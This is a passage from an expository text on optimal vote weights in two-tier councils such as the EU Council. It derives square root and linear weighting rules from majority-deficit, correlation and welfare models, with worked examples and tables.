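Let Sᵢ be the margin in constituency i, let wᵢ be its weight, and let dᵢ be its delegate's vote, +1 or −1. Kirsch minimises

E[(ΣSᵢ − Σwᵢdᵢ)²] = E[(Σ(Sᵢ − wᵢdᵢ))²].

He makes two assumptions, that a proposal is as likely as its opposite and that constituencies are independent of each other. Because of the symmetry, every term Sᵢ − wᵢdᵢ averages zero. Because of the independence, the product of two such terms from different constituencies also averages zero. Only the squares remain, and each constituency contributes

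E[(Sᵢ − wᵢdᵢ)²] = E[Sᵢ²] − 2wᵢE[dᵢSᵢ] + wᵢ².

The delegate votes with the local majority, so dᵢSᵢ is the size of the margin, |Sᵢ|. Completing the square turns the contribution into

(wᵢ − E|Sᵢ|)² + Var|Sᵢ|.

The weight appears only in the first part, which is zero when wᵢ = E|Sᵢ|, so the best weight is the constituency's expected absolute margin. Only the ratios between weights matter, because multiplying them all by the same positive number changes no decision.

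The derivation makes no assumption about how voters within a constituency influence each other. Their correlation affects the weights only through the expected margin, which is about 0.8√n for n independent voters and so gives the square root rule. If opinions are correlated across constituencies, however, the products of terms from different constituencies no longer average zero, and Kirsch and Toth obtain different weights.

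The second part, Var|Sᵢ|, is an error that no weights can remove, because a bloc vote is the same whether the local majority is large or small. In the example union with independent voters and the best weights, the root-mean-square difference between the council's total and the popular margin is about 4,500 votes. With the mild mood of the earlier sections, it is about 377,000, or 0.7% of the population.

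The choice between the two rules makes little difference compared with that error. Using linear weights for independent voters, or square root weights under the mild mood, raises the typical miss by about 5%, even with the best scaling. Kirsch and Langner show more generally that, under a shared bias, poorly chosen weights do not change the order of magnitude of the error.

### A bias that the constituency shares

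For correlated voters, Kirsch uses the collective bias model, in which each voter votes yes with the same probability, (1 + Z)/2. The bias Z runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when voters are equally likely to vote yes or no. He gives the example of a country with an influential Catholic church, whose citizens may largely agree about abortion but not about speed limits.

Given Z, each vote has mean Z and variance 1 − Z², so the average of the n votes differs from Z by a standard deviation of at most 1/√n. It follows that

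| E|S|/n − E|Z| | ≤ 1/√n.

The expected margin is therefore n·E|Z|, to within √n votes. If every bias between −1 and +1 is equally likely, E|Z| is one half and the weight is n/2. Under the mild mood, E|Z| is about 0.016 and the weight is about 0.016n. In both cases, the weights are proportional to population if E|Z| is the same everywhere.

Only the average size of the bias matters here, so this method still works when the yes-probability is always 1/3 or 2/3, a case where the equal-influence method failed. E|Z| is then 1/3, and the weight is n/3. A designer could also estimate the average bias from past votes, because in a large constituency the yes share follows Z closely.

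If two constituencies have the same population but one has biases twice as strong on average, it gets twice the votes. This follows from the aim, because its delegate speaks for a larger net number of people, but it means that a constituency gains weight when its voters agree more with one another.

Kirsch also considers biases that weaken as populations grow. If Z is equally likely to lie anywhere within a band around zero whose width shrinks like n^(−γ), the best weight grows like n^(1−γ) when γ is below one half. When γ is above one half, the coin-tossing part of the margin dominates and the best weight grows like √n.

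### Why a small deficit means more power for citizens

The mean majority deficit leads to the same weights by another route. Let S be the margin in the whole union and let D be the council's decision, +1 or −1. The majority deficit equals

(|S| − D·S)/2,

because D·S is |S| when the council sides with the majority and −|S| when it does not. On average, twice the deficit is therefore E|S| − E[D·S]. The council's rule cannot affect E|S|, the expected margin of a referendum, so the best rule is the one that makes E[D·S] as large as possible.

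D·S is the number of citizens who get their way minus the number who do not, so each citizen contributes on average the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. For independent voters, this difference is the probability of being decisive. Hence

2 × mean majority deficit = (citizens' total power in a referendum) − (citizens' total power in the two-tier system).

Minimising the majority deficit and maximising the sum of citizens' voting power are therefore the same problem. Felsenthal and Machover (1999) use this equivalence to find the best council rule. The equivalence depends on voters being independent. When voters are correlated, the rule that minimises the deficit still maximises the expected number of winners minus losers, but that number no longer measures citizens' voting power.

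Given the delegates' votes, the expected margin in the union is the sum of the terms dᵢE|Sᵢ|, again assuming independent constituencies and symmetry. The council therefore minimises the mean majority deficit by siding with the camp of delegates whose constituencies have the larger total expected margin. This is a weighted vote with weights E|Sᵢ| and a quota just over one half, and no other rule based on the delegates' votes gives a smaller mean deficit. Minimising Kirsch's squared difference gives the same weights, whether or not voters within a constituency are correlated.

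For the example union, the mean deficits (in votes) and the total power of the 55 million citizens are as follows.

| Council's weights | Total power, independent voters | Mean deficit, independent voters | Mean deficit, mild shared mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 4,488 | 715 | 85,000 |
| Square root | 4,887 | 515 | 45,000 |
| Linear | 4,787 | 565 | 42,000 |
| Referendum instead of a council | 5,917 | 0 | 0 |

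Square root weights do best when voters' preferences are independent, and linear weights do best when they are correlated, but the advantage is less than a tenth in each case. Both rules do far better than giving each constituency one vote.

### The second square root rule

If voters are independent, the mean majority deficit is smallest when each delegate's weight is proportional to the square root of the constituency's population and the quota is just over half the total weight. This result is called the second square root rule. The political theorist Peter Morriss conjectured a less precise form of it before Felsenthal and Machover proved it.

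Penrose's rule applies to delegates' power, while the second rule applies directly to their weights, so it holds however closely power follows weight. In the example union, square root weights give the smallest possible mean deficit even though they leave citizens with unequal influence. In a large council the two rules give nearly the same weights, because power tends to be roughly proportional to weight.

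The two rules still differ on the quota. Penrose's rule leaves it open, but the second rule requires a simple majority, since a higher quota makes the council reject proposals that most people want. Felsenthal and Machover calculated this effect for an enlarged EU of 28 members. The table gives their results for square root weights, along with the largest gap between any member's share of power and the share Penrose's rule prescribes.

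| Quota | Mean majority deficit | Largest departure from Penrose's shares |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 50% | 1,828 | 3.3% |
| 60% | 4,203 | 0.6% |
| 71% | 8,021 | 8.5% |

Raising the quota from one half to 60% brings citizens closer to equal influence but more than doubles the mean deficit, so the designer of a real council may have to choose between equal influence and a small deficit. The quota also affects the deficit more than moderate errors in the weights do. An Italian proposal with a quota of about 71% gave Lithuania less than half the power that Penrose's rule prescribes, yet the proposal's mean deficit of 7,552 was lower than that of the square root weights at almost the same quota.

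### How often reversals happen

Feix and colleagues derive exact formulas for the probability of a reversal with three large constituencies that have one vote each. They compare independent voters with the uniform version of the shared bias, in which every yes share is equally likely in each constituency. If the populations are equal, a reversal occurs on 16.2% of proposals with independent voters and on 12.5% with uniform shares. If the constituencies have 50%, 40% and 10% of the population, the figures rise to about 18% and 20%, because the smallest constituency has the same vote as the others but rarely contributes much to the popular margin. As its population shrinks towards zero and the other two become equal, both probabilities approach 25%.

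Larger unions have too many cases for a formula, so they simulated a million votes for each of several weighting rules, with weights proportional to a power of population. A power of zero means one vote per constituency, and a very high power lets the largest one decide alone. For five constituencies with uniform shares and populations in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 1.8 : 2.3 : 3.2, the results were:

| Weights | Reversals, uniform shares | Reversals, independent voters |
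|---|---|---|
| One vote each | about 19% | about 21.5% |
| Best power of population | about 16% (power 0.9 to 1.3) | just under 20% (power 0.45 to 0.65) |
| Largest constituency decides alone | about 24% | about 25.5% |

The simulations with independent voters used the squares of those populations, which gives the margins the same typical sizes as in the uniform model. The best voting systems are then the same, but they correspond to half the power of population. The ranges are wide because only a few different voting systems are possible with five delegates, so many powers of population lead to identical decisions. With twenty constituencies the curves are almost smooth, and the minimum lies at the square root for independent voters and at strict proportionality for uniform shares. Both results are conjectures in the paper, and Merlin confirms that he and his co-authors could not prove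 them.

A normal approximation explains the pattern for unions with many constituencies, none of them dominant. The council's weighted vote and the popular margin are then approximately jointly normal. Two such quantities with correlation ρ have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π, so reversals are rarest when the correlation is highest. For independent constituencies,

ρ = ΣwᵢE|Sᵢ| / √(Σwᵢ² · ΣE[Sᵢ²]),

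and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is greatest when the weights are proportional to E|Sᵢ|. These are Kirsch's weights again. At the best weights ρ is √(2/π), or 0.80, for independent voters, which gives reversals on 20.6% of proposals. For uniform shares it is √3/2, or 0.87, and reversals occur on one proposal in six. Five constituencies already come close to both figures.

In large constituencies, the strength of a shared mood does not affect the probability of a reversal. Feix and colleagues include a variant in which the yes share is uniform within a narrower band, such as 40% to 60%, which multiplies every margin by the same factor and leaves the reversal probability unchanged. The case for linear weights therefore holds for mild moods too. The shape of the distribution does matter. A normally distributed mood gives a reversal probability of 20.6%, the same as for independent voters,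 even though its reversals overrule many more people.

### Where the measures part

In small unions, the weights that minimise the mean deficit do not necessarily make reversals rarest. Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues (2014), in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations*, derive exact probabilities for three constituencies of independent voters and show that square root weights do not minimise reversals in some federations.

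Suppose three constituencies have 17, 4 and 4 million voters. Their square root weights are 4.12, 2 and 2, so the largest constituency decides every proposal, and the council goes against the popular majority on 19.1% of them. With one vote per constituency, the formula that Feix and colleagues give for independent voters yields a lower reversal rate of 17.9%. However, the average majority overruled in a reversal is then about 2,090 votes, compared with 1,830 under square root weights. The mean majority deficit is therefore 374 votes with one vote each and 350 with square root weights. One vote each is better for a designer who wants the fewest reversals, while square root weights are better for one who also counts how many people are overruled.

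## Voters who influence one another, within and across constituencies

In the models so far, voters agree because the same mood affects them, and constituencies vote independently. Under the majority-agreement aim, a mood of equal strength in every constituency moves the best weights from the square root rule to the linear rule. If voters instead agree because they influence one another, the square root rule can remain best even with substantial correlation. If voters also influence one another across constituencies, the best weights include a constant that is the same for every constituency, and small constituencies can get even more weight than under the square root rule.

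### Voters who follow the average opinion

The standard model of mutual influence is the Curie-Weiss model, which Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss proposed in the early twentieth century to study how materials become magnetic. It treats a magnet as many tiny magnets that point up or down, each pulled towards the average direction of all the others. In the voting version, up and down become yes and no. Physicists call it a mean-field model because each magnet, or voter, responds to the average of the others and not to particular neighbours.

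Let m be the average vote in a constituency, with yes counted as +1 and no as −1, so that m = 0.2 means 60% in favour. Given everybody else's votes, a voter's odds of voting yes are e^(2βm) to 1, where the coupling strength β measures how closely voters follow each other. At β = 0, they vote independently, each choosing yes with probability 1/2.

Suppose 60% of a constituency is in favour. If the strength of influence β is 0.5, each voter then votes yes with probability 55%, so the majority tends to shrink back towards an even split. If β is 1.2, the probability is 61.8%, so the majority tends to grow to about 83% and stay there. When the majority is small, a voter's average vote is about β times the constituency's average vote, so the critical strength is β = 1. Opinion stays close to an even split when β is below 1, while above 1 the constituency forms a consensus for one side or the other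 with equal probability.

The model gives each voting pattern a probability proportional to exp(βS²/2n), where S is the margin and n the number of voters. A lopsided pattern is therefore more likely than a balanced one, but there are far fewer lopsided patterns, because the number of patterns with margin S falls roughly like exp(−S²/2n). The probability of a margin S is roughly proportional to the product of the two, exp(−(1 − β)S²/2n). For β below 1, the margin is thus approximately normal with variance n/(1 − β). At β = 1 the two exponents cancel, and much larger margins become common.

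If constituencies are independent of each other, the weight that minimises the democracy deficit is still the expected margin. Kirsch and Langner report how it grows:

| Coupling strength | Best weight | Weight of 4 million people relative to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | 0.8√n/√(1 − β) | 2 |
| Exactly 1 | proportional to n^(3/4) | 2.8 |
| Above 1 | proportional to n | 4 |

Below the critical strength, voters are positively correlated, but the square root rule still holds because the correlation between two voters shrinks as the constituency grows. According to *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, this correlation is approximately β/((1 − β)n). At β = 0.5, it is one in a million for a constituency of one million and one in four million for one of four million. The correlation shrinks because the model assumes that one voter's influence on another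 is β/n, but a newspaper or a popular governor can sway everyone in a large constituency as much as in a small one.

Coupling can also differ between constituencies. A constituency with β = 0.75 should have twice the weight of an equally large one whose voters are independent. The difference becomes extreme when one constituency is above the critical strength and the other is below it. One million voters with β = 1.2 have an expected margin of about 659,000, while 25 million voters with β = 0.5 have one of about 5,600. The smaller constituency should therefore have more than a hundred times the weight of the larger one, which few unions would accept.

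### Correlated delegates

Kirsch's derivation of the weights needed independent constituencies, and the general case requires a system of equations. As before, let Sᵢ be the margin in constituency i, S the margin in the whole union, wᵢ the weight, and dᵢ the delegate's vote, +1 or −1. The democracy deficit is E[(S − Σwⱼdⱼ)²]. Setting its derivative with respect to each weight to zero gives one equation per constituency:

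Σⱼ E[dᵢdⱼ] wⱼ = E[dᵢS].

Here E[dᵢdⱼ] is the probability that delegates i and j agree minus the probability that they disagree, and E[dᵢS] is the average popular margin for the side delegate i takes. If constituencies are independent, all terms with i ≠ j are zero on both sides of the equation, so wᵢ = E|Sᵢ| again.

These are also the equations of a least-squares regression that predicts the popular margin from the delegates' votes. A delegate therefore gets a large weight if their vote improves the prediction beyond what the other votes contribute. In Kirsch and Toth's *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters* (2021), the solution is unique whenever every combination of delegates' votes has some chance of occurring.

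The same weights also minimise the mean majority deficit when constituencies are independent. The rule with the smallest mean deficit passes a proposal when the expected popular margin, given all the delegates' votes, is positive. When constituencies are dependent, however, that expectation need not be a weighted sum of the votes, so the best rule need not be a weighted vote with these weights.

### Equal coupling within and across borders

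Kirsch and Toth solve the equations for M constituencies whose voters all influence one another with the same coupling β. The influence between a voter in constituency i and one in constituency j has strength β/√(nᵢnⱼ). The critical value of β is 1/M instead of 1, because voters are influenced by every constituency and not just their own.

Below the critical strength, the margins divided by √n are jointly normal, by the same counting argument as for one constituency. Each has variance 1 + γ and each pair has covariance γ, where γ = β/(1 − Mβ). Any two margins therefore have the correlation

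ρ = β/(1 − (M − 1)β).

The delegates' votes are the signs of these margins. By the rule for signs of normal variables in the previous section, the probability that two delegates agree minus the probability that they disagree is

a = (2/π) arcsin ρ.

On the other side of the equations, E[dᵢS] is proportional to √nᵢ + γη, where η is the sum of the square roots of all the populations. Solving the system gives

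wᵢ ∝ C₁√nᵢ + C₂η,

C₁ = (1 + (M − 1)a)(1 − Mβ),

C₂ = (1 + (M − 1)a)β − a.

The best weight is therefore a multiple of √n plus a constant that is the same for every constituency. At β = 0 the constant is zero, which gives the square root rule. For any β between 0 and 1/M, the constant is positive because a is smaller than ρ.

That inequality also explains the constant. The delegates' votes are less correlated than the margins behind them, because a vote shows only which side won. Knowing how the other delegates voted therefore leaves some uncertainty about the margins in their constituencies, and each delegate's vote reduces that uncertainty a little. In this model a small constituency's vote is as good an indicator of opinion elsewhere as a large one's, so every delegate gets the same bonus.

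The formula has the same form when coupling is stronger within constituencies than between them. The constant disappears only when there is no coupling between constituencies, however strongly voters within a constituency influence each other, as long as that influence stays below the critical strength.

### The union of five constituencies

In the example union M = 5, so the critical strength is 0.2. Suppose β = 0.15. Then γ = 0.6, ρ = 0.375 and a = 0.245, so any two delegates agree on about 62% of proposals. The correlation between two individual voters is still tiny, at 0.6 in a million in the constituency of one million.

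For the smallest constituency, the equation is

w₁ + 0.245(w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅) = 6,308.

The popular margin in the union averages 6,308 votes in favour of whichever side this constituency takes, although its own expected margin is only 1,009. The rest comes from voters elsewhere who tend to lean the same way. The five equations together give:

| Population (millions) | E[dᵢS], votes | Best weight, votes | Share of weight | Share under square root rule |
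|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,308 | 2,155 | 11.3% | 6.7% |
| 4 | 6,939 | 2,990 | 15.6% | 13.3% |
| 9 | 7,569 | 3,825 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 16 | 8,200 | 4,660 | 24.4% | 26.7% |
| 25 | 8,831 | 5,495 | 28.7% | 33.3% |

These weights are proportional to √n + 1.58, where n is the constituency's population in millions. The largest constituency has 2.6 times the weight of the smallest, compared with 5 times under the square root rule and 25 times under the linear rule.

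The new weights reverse the result of one division of the council. With square root weights, the constituencies of 25 and 9 million people outvote the other three by 8 to 7. With the new weights they lose by 9,320 to 9,805, although they contain 34 of the union's 55 million people.

Stronger coupling moves the weights further from the linear rule. At β = 0.19 the largest constituency has only 1.7 times the weight of the smallest, and as β approaches 0.2 the weights approach equality. From about β = 0.18, any three delegates outvote any two, so the council decides exactly as if the weights were equal.

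Using the best weights reduces the error only slightly, as it did for independent constituencies. At β = 0.15, the council's total typically misses the popular margin by about 6,320 votes with the best weights, 6,430 with square root weights, 6,730 with equal weights and 7,110 with linear weights, when each set is scaled as well as possible. Linear weights do worst even though voters are positively correlated both within and across constituencies.

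### When weights stop mattering

Above the critical strength 1/M, all constituencies lean the same way, so the council of a large union is almost always unanimous. Every E[dᵢdⱼ] then equals 1, and the equations reduce to a single condition on the sum of the weights. Any positive weights satisfy it after rescaling, and they all lead to the same decisions.

Kirsch and Langner find the same result when a single mood covers the whole union. The democracy deficit then depends, to a close approximation, only on the total weight. If all voters in the union shared the mild mood of the earlier sections, the delegates of the constituencies of one and four million would disagree on fewer than 2% of proposals.

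This indifference to the weights applies to the democracy deficit but not to equal influence. A delegate can be decisive only when the others are divided, so equal influence depends entirely on the rare proposals that split the council, where the weights still matter.

### Hostile constituencies

Coupling can also be negative, so that voters in one constituency tend to oppose what voters in another support. Kirsch and Toth consider a union of two hostile blocs, with positive coupling inside each bloc and equally strong negative coupling between them. Below the critical strength, the constant is proportional to the difference between the two blocs' sums of the square roots of their constituencies' populations. It is added to the weights of constituencies in the bloc with the larger sum and subtracted from the weights of those in the other bloc.

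A small constituency in the weaker bloc can have a negative best weight, because negative coupling with the other bloc can subtract more than the square root term adds. Suppose that in the example union the constituencies of 25, 16 and 9 million form one bloc and those of 4 and 1 million the other, and that coupling is 0.3 within each constituency, 0.15 between constituencies of the same bloc and −0.15 between the blocs. The smallest constituency's best weight is then about minus a tenth of the largest one's, because a yes from its delegate is mainly a sign that the rest of the union is opposed.

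If an optimal weight is negative, the theoretical minimum of the democracy deficit cannot be reached in practice. No constituency is likely to accept a negative weight, and one that did would have a reason to vote against its real preference. Negative optimal weights can also arise when every constituency is hostile to every other, because all the weights then fall by the same constant and the smallest may drop below zero. In the extreme case of strong hostility among an even number of equally large constituencies, the council always splits in half, the popular margin is close to zero, and the best weights are all zero.

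### Moods that cross borders

Opinions can also be correlated across constituencies without voters influencing one another, because a union-wide recession or scandal can affect every constituency at once. Toth's 2020 doctoral thesis introduced collective bias models that combine such shared factors with local ones, and Kirsch and Toth developed them further. In the additive version, the bias in constituency i is the sum of a global bias Z, shared by the whole union, and a local bias Yᵢ, and each voter says yes with probability (1 + Z + Yᵢ)/2.

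The best weight is again a sum of two terms, but the one that depends on population is linear:

wᵢ = C₁αᵢ + C₂,

where αᵢ is the constituency's share of the union's population. The linear term reflects how much more voters agree within a constituency than across borders, and the constant comes from the correlation between constituencies.

Suppose the global bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between −g and g and each local bias anywhere between −ℓ and ℓ, with g no larger than ℓ. Then

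wᵢ ∝ αᵢ + g²/(3ℓ² + (M − 1)g²).

Without a global bias, this is the linear rule. If the two biases are equally strong, the constant is 1/(M + 2), which is 1/7 in the example union. The five constituencies then have 9.4%, 12.6%, 17.9%, 25.3% and 34.8% of the weight. With these weights, the council makes exactly the same decisions as it would with square root weights, even though each constituency's typical margin grows in proportion to its population.

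Kirsch and Toth remark that the square root rule usually favours small constituencies even more than this formula does. In the example union, however, the smallest constituency has 9.4% of the weight under the formula and 6.7% under the square root rule. The constant in the formula accounts for nearly half of the total weight in a union of 27 members with equally strong global and local biases.

The formula has the same form as the allocation of votes in the US Electoral College. Kirsch and Toth believe theirs is the first theoretical justification of that arrangement, though it supports the form more than the specific numbers. With uniform biases, the Electoral College's constant of two votes per state, out of 538, is best if the nationwide bias is only about 13% as strong as the state biases. A stronger nationwide bias would require a larger constant.

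The constant can be negative here too, even without hostility. In one example, the global bias is either +g or −g, and the local bias is weaker than g half the time and more than three times as strong as g the other half. The smallest constituencies may then have negative best weights. Kirsch and Toth prove that this cannot happen if the global and local biases follow the same distribution.

### Estimating the coupling from votes

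To use the Curie-Weiss model, a designer needs a value of β for each constituency. Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, estimate it by maximum likelihood from the results of past votes, assuming that voters influence each other only within their own constituency. Their estimate is the value of β at which the model's expected squared margin equals the average squared margin observed. It converges to the true value as the number of observed votes grows, but calculating it exactly requires summing over all possible voting patterns, whose number grows exponentially with the population.

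*Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure* avoids that sum by using the formulas for large populations. Below the critical strength, the estimate is simply

β ≈ 1 − n/T.

If the squared margins in a constituency of one million voters average four million, so that a typical margin is 2,000 votes, its coupling is about 0.75. Estimating the coupling from 50 observed votes gives a standard error of about 0.05. *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Curie-Weiss Model* (2025) covers the case where only some of the voters' choices are available.

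The estimated coupling β then determines the weight, and Ballesteros and colleagues prove that of two equally large constituencies, the one with the stronger coupling gets the larger weight. Below the critical strength, however, β cancels. Substituting the estimate β = 1 − n/T into the formula 0.8√n/√(1 − β) gives 0.8√T, or 0.8 times the root-mean-square margin. A designer could therefore have calculated the example constituency's weight of about 1,600 votes from the past margins without the model. Above the critical strength, the factor is close to 1 instead of 0.8, so the model affects the result only modestly.

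The model also fits ordinary election results awkwardly. In a constituency of one million, typical margins of 50,000 votes (52.5% to 47.5%) imply a β of about 1.001, and even typical results of 60% to 40% imply only about 1.014. Coupling would have to lie within a narrow band around the critical strength, β = 1, in every constituency, and the approximation gives no estimate when the data imply a β very close to 1. Well above the critical strength, the model predicts a majority of nearly the same size on every proposal. A mood that changes from one proposal to the next produces a wide range of majorities without such fine tuning.

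The 2025 estimates leave out influence across borders, so they cannot be used to calculate the constant term in the weights. *Reconstructing the Probability Measure of a Multi-group Curie-Weiss Model with Interacting Groups* (2026) includes that influence for two groups of voters. A union of many interacting members would need estimates of how strongly voters influence one another both within and between constituencies.

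## Highest total welfare: the weight as an expected margin

Total welfare, unlike majority agreement, also depends on how much citizens care. If everybody cares equally, the best weight is again the expected absolute margin, which leads to the square root rule when preferences are independent and the linear rule when they are correlated. If losses usually outweigh gains, the best quota is above one half. When preferences are correlated, the weights that maximise total welfare distribute it unequally.

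### What a delegate's vote reveals

In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) describe a proposal by how much each citizen gains if it passes, with losses counted as negative gains. If the council rejects the proposal, everybody gets zero. Each delegate votes yes or no based on the gains and losses at home, and the council's decision can depend only on those votes. Barberà and Jackson look for the council rule with the largest expected total gain.

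Take any combination of delegates' votes. Rejection yields zero, so the council should pass the proposal if the expected total gain, given those votes, is positive. If constituencies are independent of each other, a delegate's vote gives information only about that delegate's own constituency. The expected total is then a sum with one term per constituency. Let Gᵢ be the total gain in constituency i if the proposal passes, and define

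yes weight of i = E[Gᵢ | delegate i votes yes],

no weight of i = −E[Gᵢ | delegate i votes no].

The best rule passes a proposal when the yes weights of the delegates in favour add up to more than the no weights of the delegates against. Barberà and Jackson prove that any other rule that maximises expected welfare can differ from this one only when the two sums are equal, in which case both decisions are equally good.

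Suppose that every citizen gains or loses one unit, that delegates follow the local majority, and that a proposal is as likely as its opposite. Then Gᵢ is the margin Sᵢ. The margin is positive when the delegate votes yes, so the yes weight is its expected value in that case, E|Sᵢ|. The no weight is the same by symmetry, and both are Kirsch's weights.

The rule with the smallest mean majority deficit maximises the expected number of winners minus losers, however voters' preferences are correlated. When everybody has one unit at stake, that number is total welfare, so the rule also achieves Barberà and Jackson's aim of maximising total welfare. They remark on this agreement in the special case of large constituencies with independent voters. The two aims differ only if some citizens care more than others or losses count for more than gains.

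In Barberà and Jackson's first example, three constituencies have 1, 1 and 3 independent voters. Their expected margins are 1, 1 and 1.5. Linear weights let the constituency of three decide every vote. The best weights let any two delegates outvote the third, so they are equivalent to one vote each. Of the 32 possible preference patterns, the council overrules the majority of voters in six under linear weights and in two under one vote each. On average, winners outnumber losers by 1.5 under linear weights, by 1.75 under one vote each and by 1.875 in a referendum.

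The theorem also covers delegates who don't always follow the local majority. If a delegate sides with the majority only 75% of the time, whatever the size of the margin, the expected surplus behind a yes vote is halved, and so is the best weight. A delegate whose votes are unrelated to what citizens want, such as a dictator's, gets no weight. If citizens have twice as much at stake, their delegate gets twice the weight. Barberà and Jackson treat every citizen's stake as equal in their applications, partly because utilities are hard to assess. A real union would have another reason to do this, since members would otherwise gain votes by overstating how much they care.

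### When the quota should exceed one half

Suppose that in every constituency the expected harm behind a no vote is γ times the expected benefit behind a yes vote. Barberà and Jackson call γ the bias, and a value above 1 favours the status quo. The council should then pass a proposal if the weight in favour exceeds γ times the weight against. If Y is the share of the total weight in favour, this means Y > γ(1 − Y), or

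Y > γ/(1 + γ).

The best quota is one half if γ = 1, two thirds if γ = 2 and three quarters if γ = 3. Any quota well above one half was a mistake under the mean majority deficit, because that measure treats all citizens' stakes as equal. A supermajority can increase welfare if the losers from a typical contested proposal would lose more than the others would gain.

The bias determines the quota and the expected surpluses determine the weights, so a designer can work out the quota and the weights separately. A delegate's influence still depends on both. For example, if three constituencies have 1, 1 and 3 voters, and the voters in the largest always agree, the best weights are 1, 1 and 3. With γ = 1, the largest constituency decides alone. With γ = 2, it needs the support of at least one other.

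If the bias differs between constituencies, the best rule may not be a weighted vote. Suppose there are three constituencies and all yes and no weights are 1, except that the third constituency's no weight is above 2. A no vote from the third then defeats any proposal, and otherwise the majority of the three decides. Barberà and Jackson compare this to the vetoes in the UN Security Council.

### Blocks of like-minded citizens

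To turn expected surpluses into a rule for population, Barberà and Jackson divide each constituency into equally large blocks, such as farmers or union members. Everybody in a block wants the same thing, and each block independently favours yes or no with probability one half. With N blocks of p people, the best weight is p times the expected margin among N independent voters:

w = p · 2⁻ᴺ Σₓ (N choose x) |2x − N|,

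where x is the number of blocks in favour. The sum gives 1 for one or two blocks, 1.5 for three or four, 1.875 for five or six, and approaches 0.8√N as N grows.

Barberà and Jackson consider two versions. If blocks have the same size everywhere, p is constant and a larger constituency has more blocks, so weights follow the square root rule once there are more than a few blocks. If every constituency has the same number of blocks, the sum is constant and a larger constituency has larger blocks, so weights are exactly proportional to population.

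The correlation between two citizens explains the difference. Citizens in the same block always want the same thing, and citizens in different blocks have independent preferences. Two citizens are in the same block with probability about 1/N, where N is the number of blocks, so the average correlation r is also about 1/N. If the number of blocks is fixed, r is the same in every constituency, but if the size of the blocks is fixed, r falls in inverse proportion to population, as it did for voters who influence each other weakly.

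With blocks of one million people, the correlation is about 0.012 between two Germans and about 0.12 between two Austrians. The German figure is thirty times the correlation under the mild mood in the earlier sections. Square root weights are still nearly optimal.

Reality is probably between the two versions. Barberà and Jackson think that even Luxembourg and Malta have more than one block, but that the smallest countries have fewer blocks than the largest. If the number of blocks grows like nᵇ, with b between 0 and 1, the best weight grows like n^(1 − b/2) when there are many blocks.

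### The Nice Treaty and the draft Constitution

The EU had two competing proposals for the Council at the time. Under the Nice Treaty of 2000, a proposal needed 255 of 345 votes, and large countries had far fewer votes per inhabitant than small ones. The draft Constitution of 2003 proposed weights proportional to population. As a first approximation, Barberà and Jackson ignore the further conditions in both proposals, such as a minimum number of supporting countries. They ask which pattern of preferences would justify each proposal, without claiming that either was optimal.

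The draft Constitution's weights are exactly right if every country has the same number of blocks. The Nice weights are close to those for blocks of fixed size. Regressing the Nice votes on the block-model weights gives an R² (the share of variation explained) of 96% with blocks of one million people and 95% with blocks of two million, compared with 81% for weights proportional to population.

Barberà and Jackson (2003), in a draft of *On the Weights of Nations*, list the figures country by country, with each model's weights scaled to fit the Nice votes as closely as possible. A selection:

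| Country | Population (millions) | Nice votes | Blocks of one million | Proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 82.8 | 29 | 33.4 | 48.3 |
| France | 59.3 | 29 | 28.4 | 34.6 |
| Spain | 40.0 | 27 | 22.9 | 23.3 |
| Romania | 22.4 | 14 | 16.9 | 13.1 |
| Netherlands | 15.9 | 13 | 14.2 | 9.3 |
| Austria | 8.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 4.7 |
| Latvia | 2.4 | 4 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| Malta | 0.4 | 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

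Spain has about four more votes than either model gives it, and Germany has fewer than either gives it. Austria and Latvia have close to the number of votes that the model with fixed blocks gives them, and two to three times their proportional votes.

The 96% shows only that the Nice votes resemble a square root rule. Whether they produce high welfare depends on how Europeans' preferences are actually correlated. Blocks of one million people are also implausible for the smallest members, because they imply that everybody in Malta agrees on every proposal. Much smaller blocks would avoid this problem and still give the square root rule.

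The regressions use only populations and treaty votes. For evidence on preferences, Barberà and Jackson used data from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, in a 2004 working paper. They derived weights from the data and compared the two proposals with them. In the published article, they call that analysis preliminary and leave a detailed study of preferences within EU countries to later research.

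Nice's 73.9% quota is best if losses are about 2.8 times as large as gains, a ratio that Barberà and Jackson round to 3. The draft Constitution's 65% quota, which is also the EU's population quota today, is best if they are 1.86 times as large. Barberà and Jackson offer no evidence that losses exceed gains by this much.

### Why the most welfare is not equal welfare

Maximising total welfare can give citizens of different constituencies very different chances of getting their way. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two constituencies have one block each and a third has five. The best weights are 1, 1 and 1.875, so any two delegates outvote the third. Citizens of the small constituencies get their way 75% of the time and citizens of the large one 59%. If the large constituency has seven blocks, its weight rises to 2.19 and it decides alone. Its citizens then get their way 66% of the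 time and the others 50%.

Beisbart and Bovens (2007) examined equal expected welfare for every citizen in the union as a separate aim alongside the highest total. Beisbart and Hartmann (2010), in *Welfarist evaluations of decision rules under interstate utility dependencies*, set out the two cases compared here. In the first, each citizen's gain from a proposal is independent of everyone else's. In the second, all citizens of a constituency gain or lose the same amount. In both cases, constituencies are independent of each other, and a delegate votes yes if the constituency's average gain is positive.

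Let m be the expected absolute value of a constituency's average gain from a proposal, and let β be its delegate's Penrose-Banzhaf measure. The delegate votes yes on half of all proposals, which would give the average citizen an expected gain of m if passed, and no on the other half, which would give an expected loss of m. Voting yes instead of no raises the chance that the council passes a proposal by β. The average citizen's expected welfare is therefore mβ/2, and the total for the constituency's n citizens is nmβ/2.

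For the highest total welfare, the delegate's weight should be proportional to nm. For equal welfare, mβ must be the same everywhere, so the delegate's power β should be proportional to 1/m. If all gains and losses are one unit, m equals the conditional influence κ from the section on equal influence, and equal welfare is the same as equal conditional influence.

Like κ, m shrinks as 1/√n when citizens are independent, so both aims lead to the square root rule. With perfect correlation, m is the same in every constituency, so the highest total requires linear weights, while equal welfare requires one vote per constituency.

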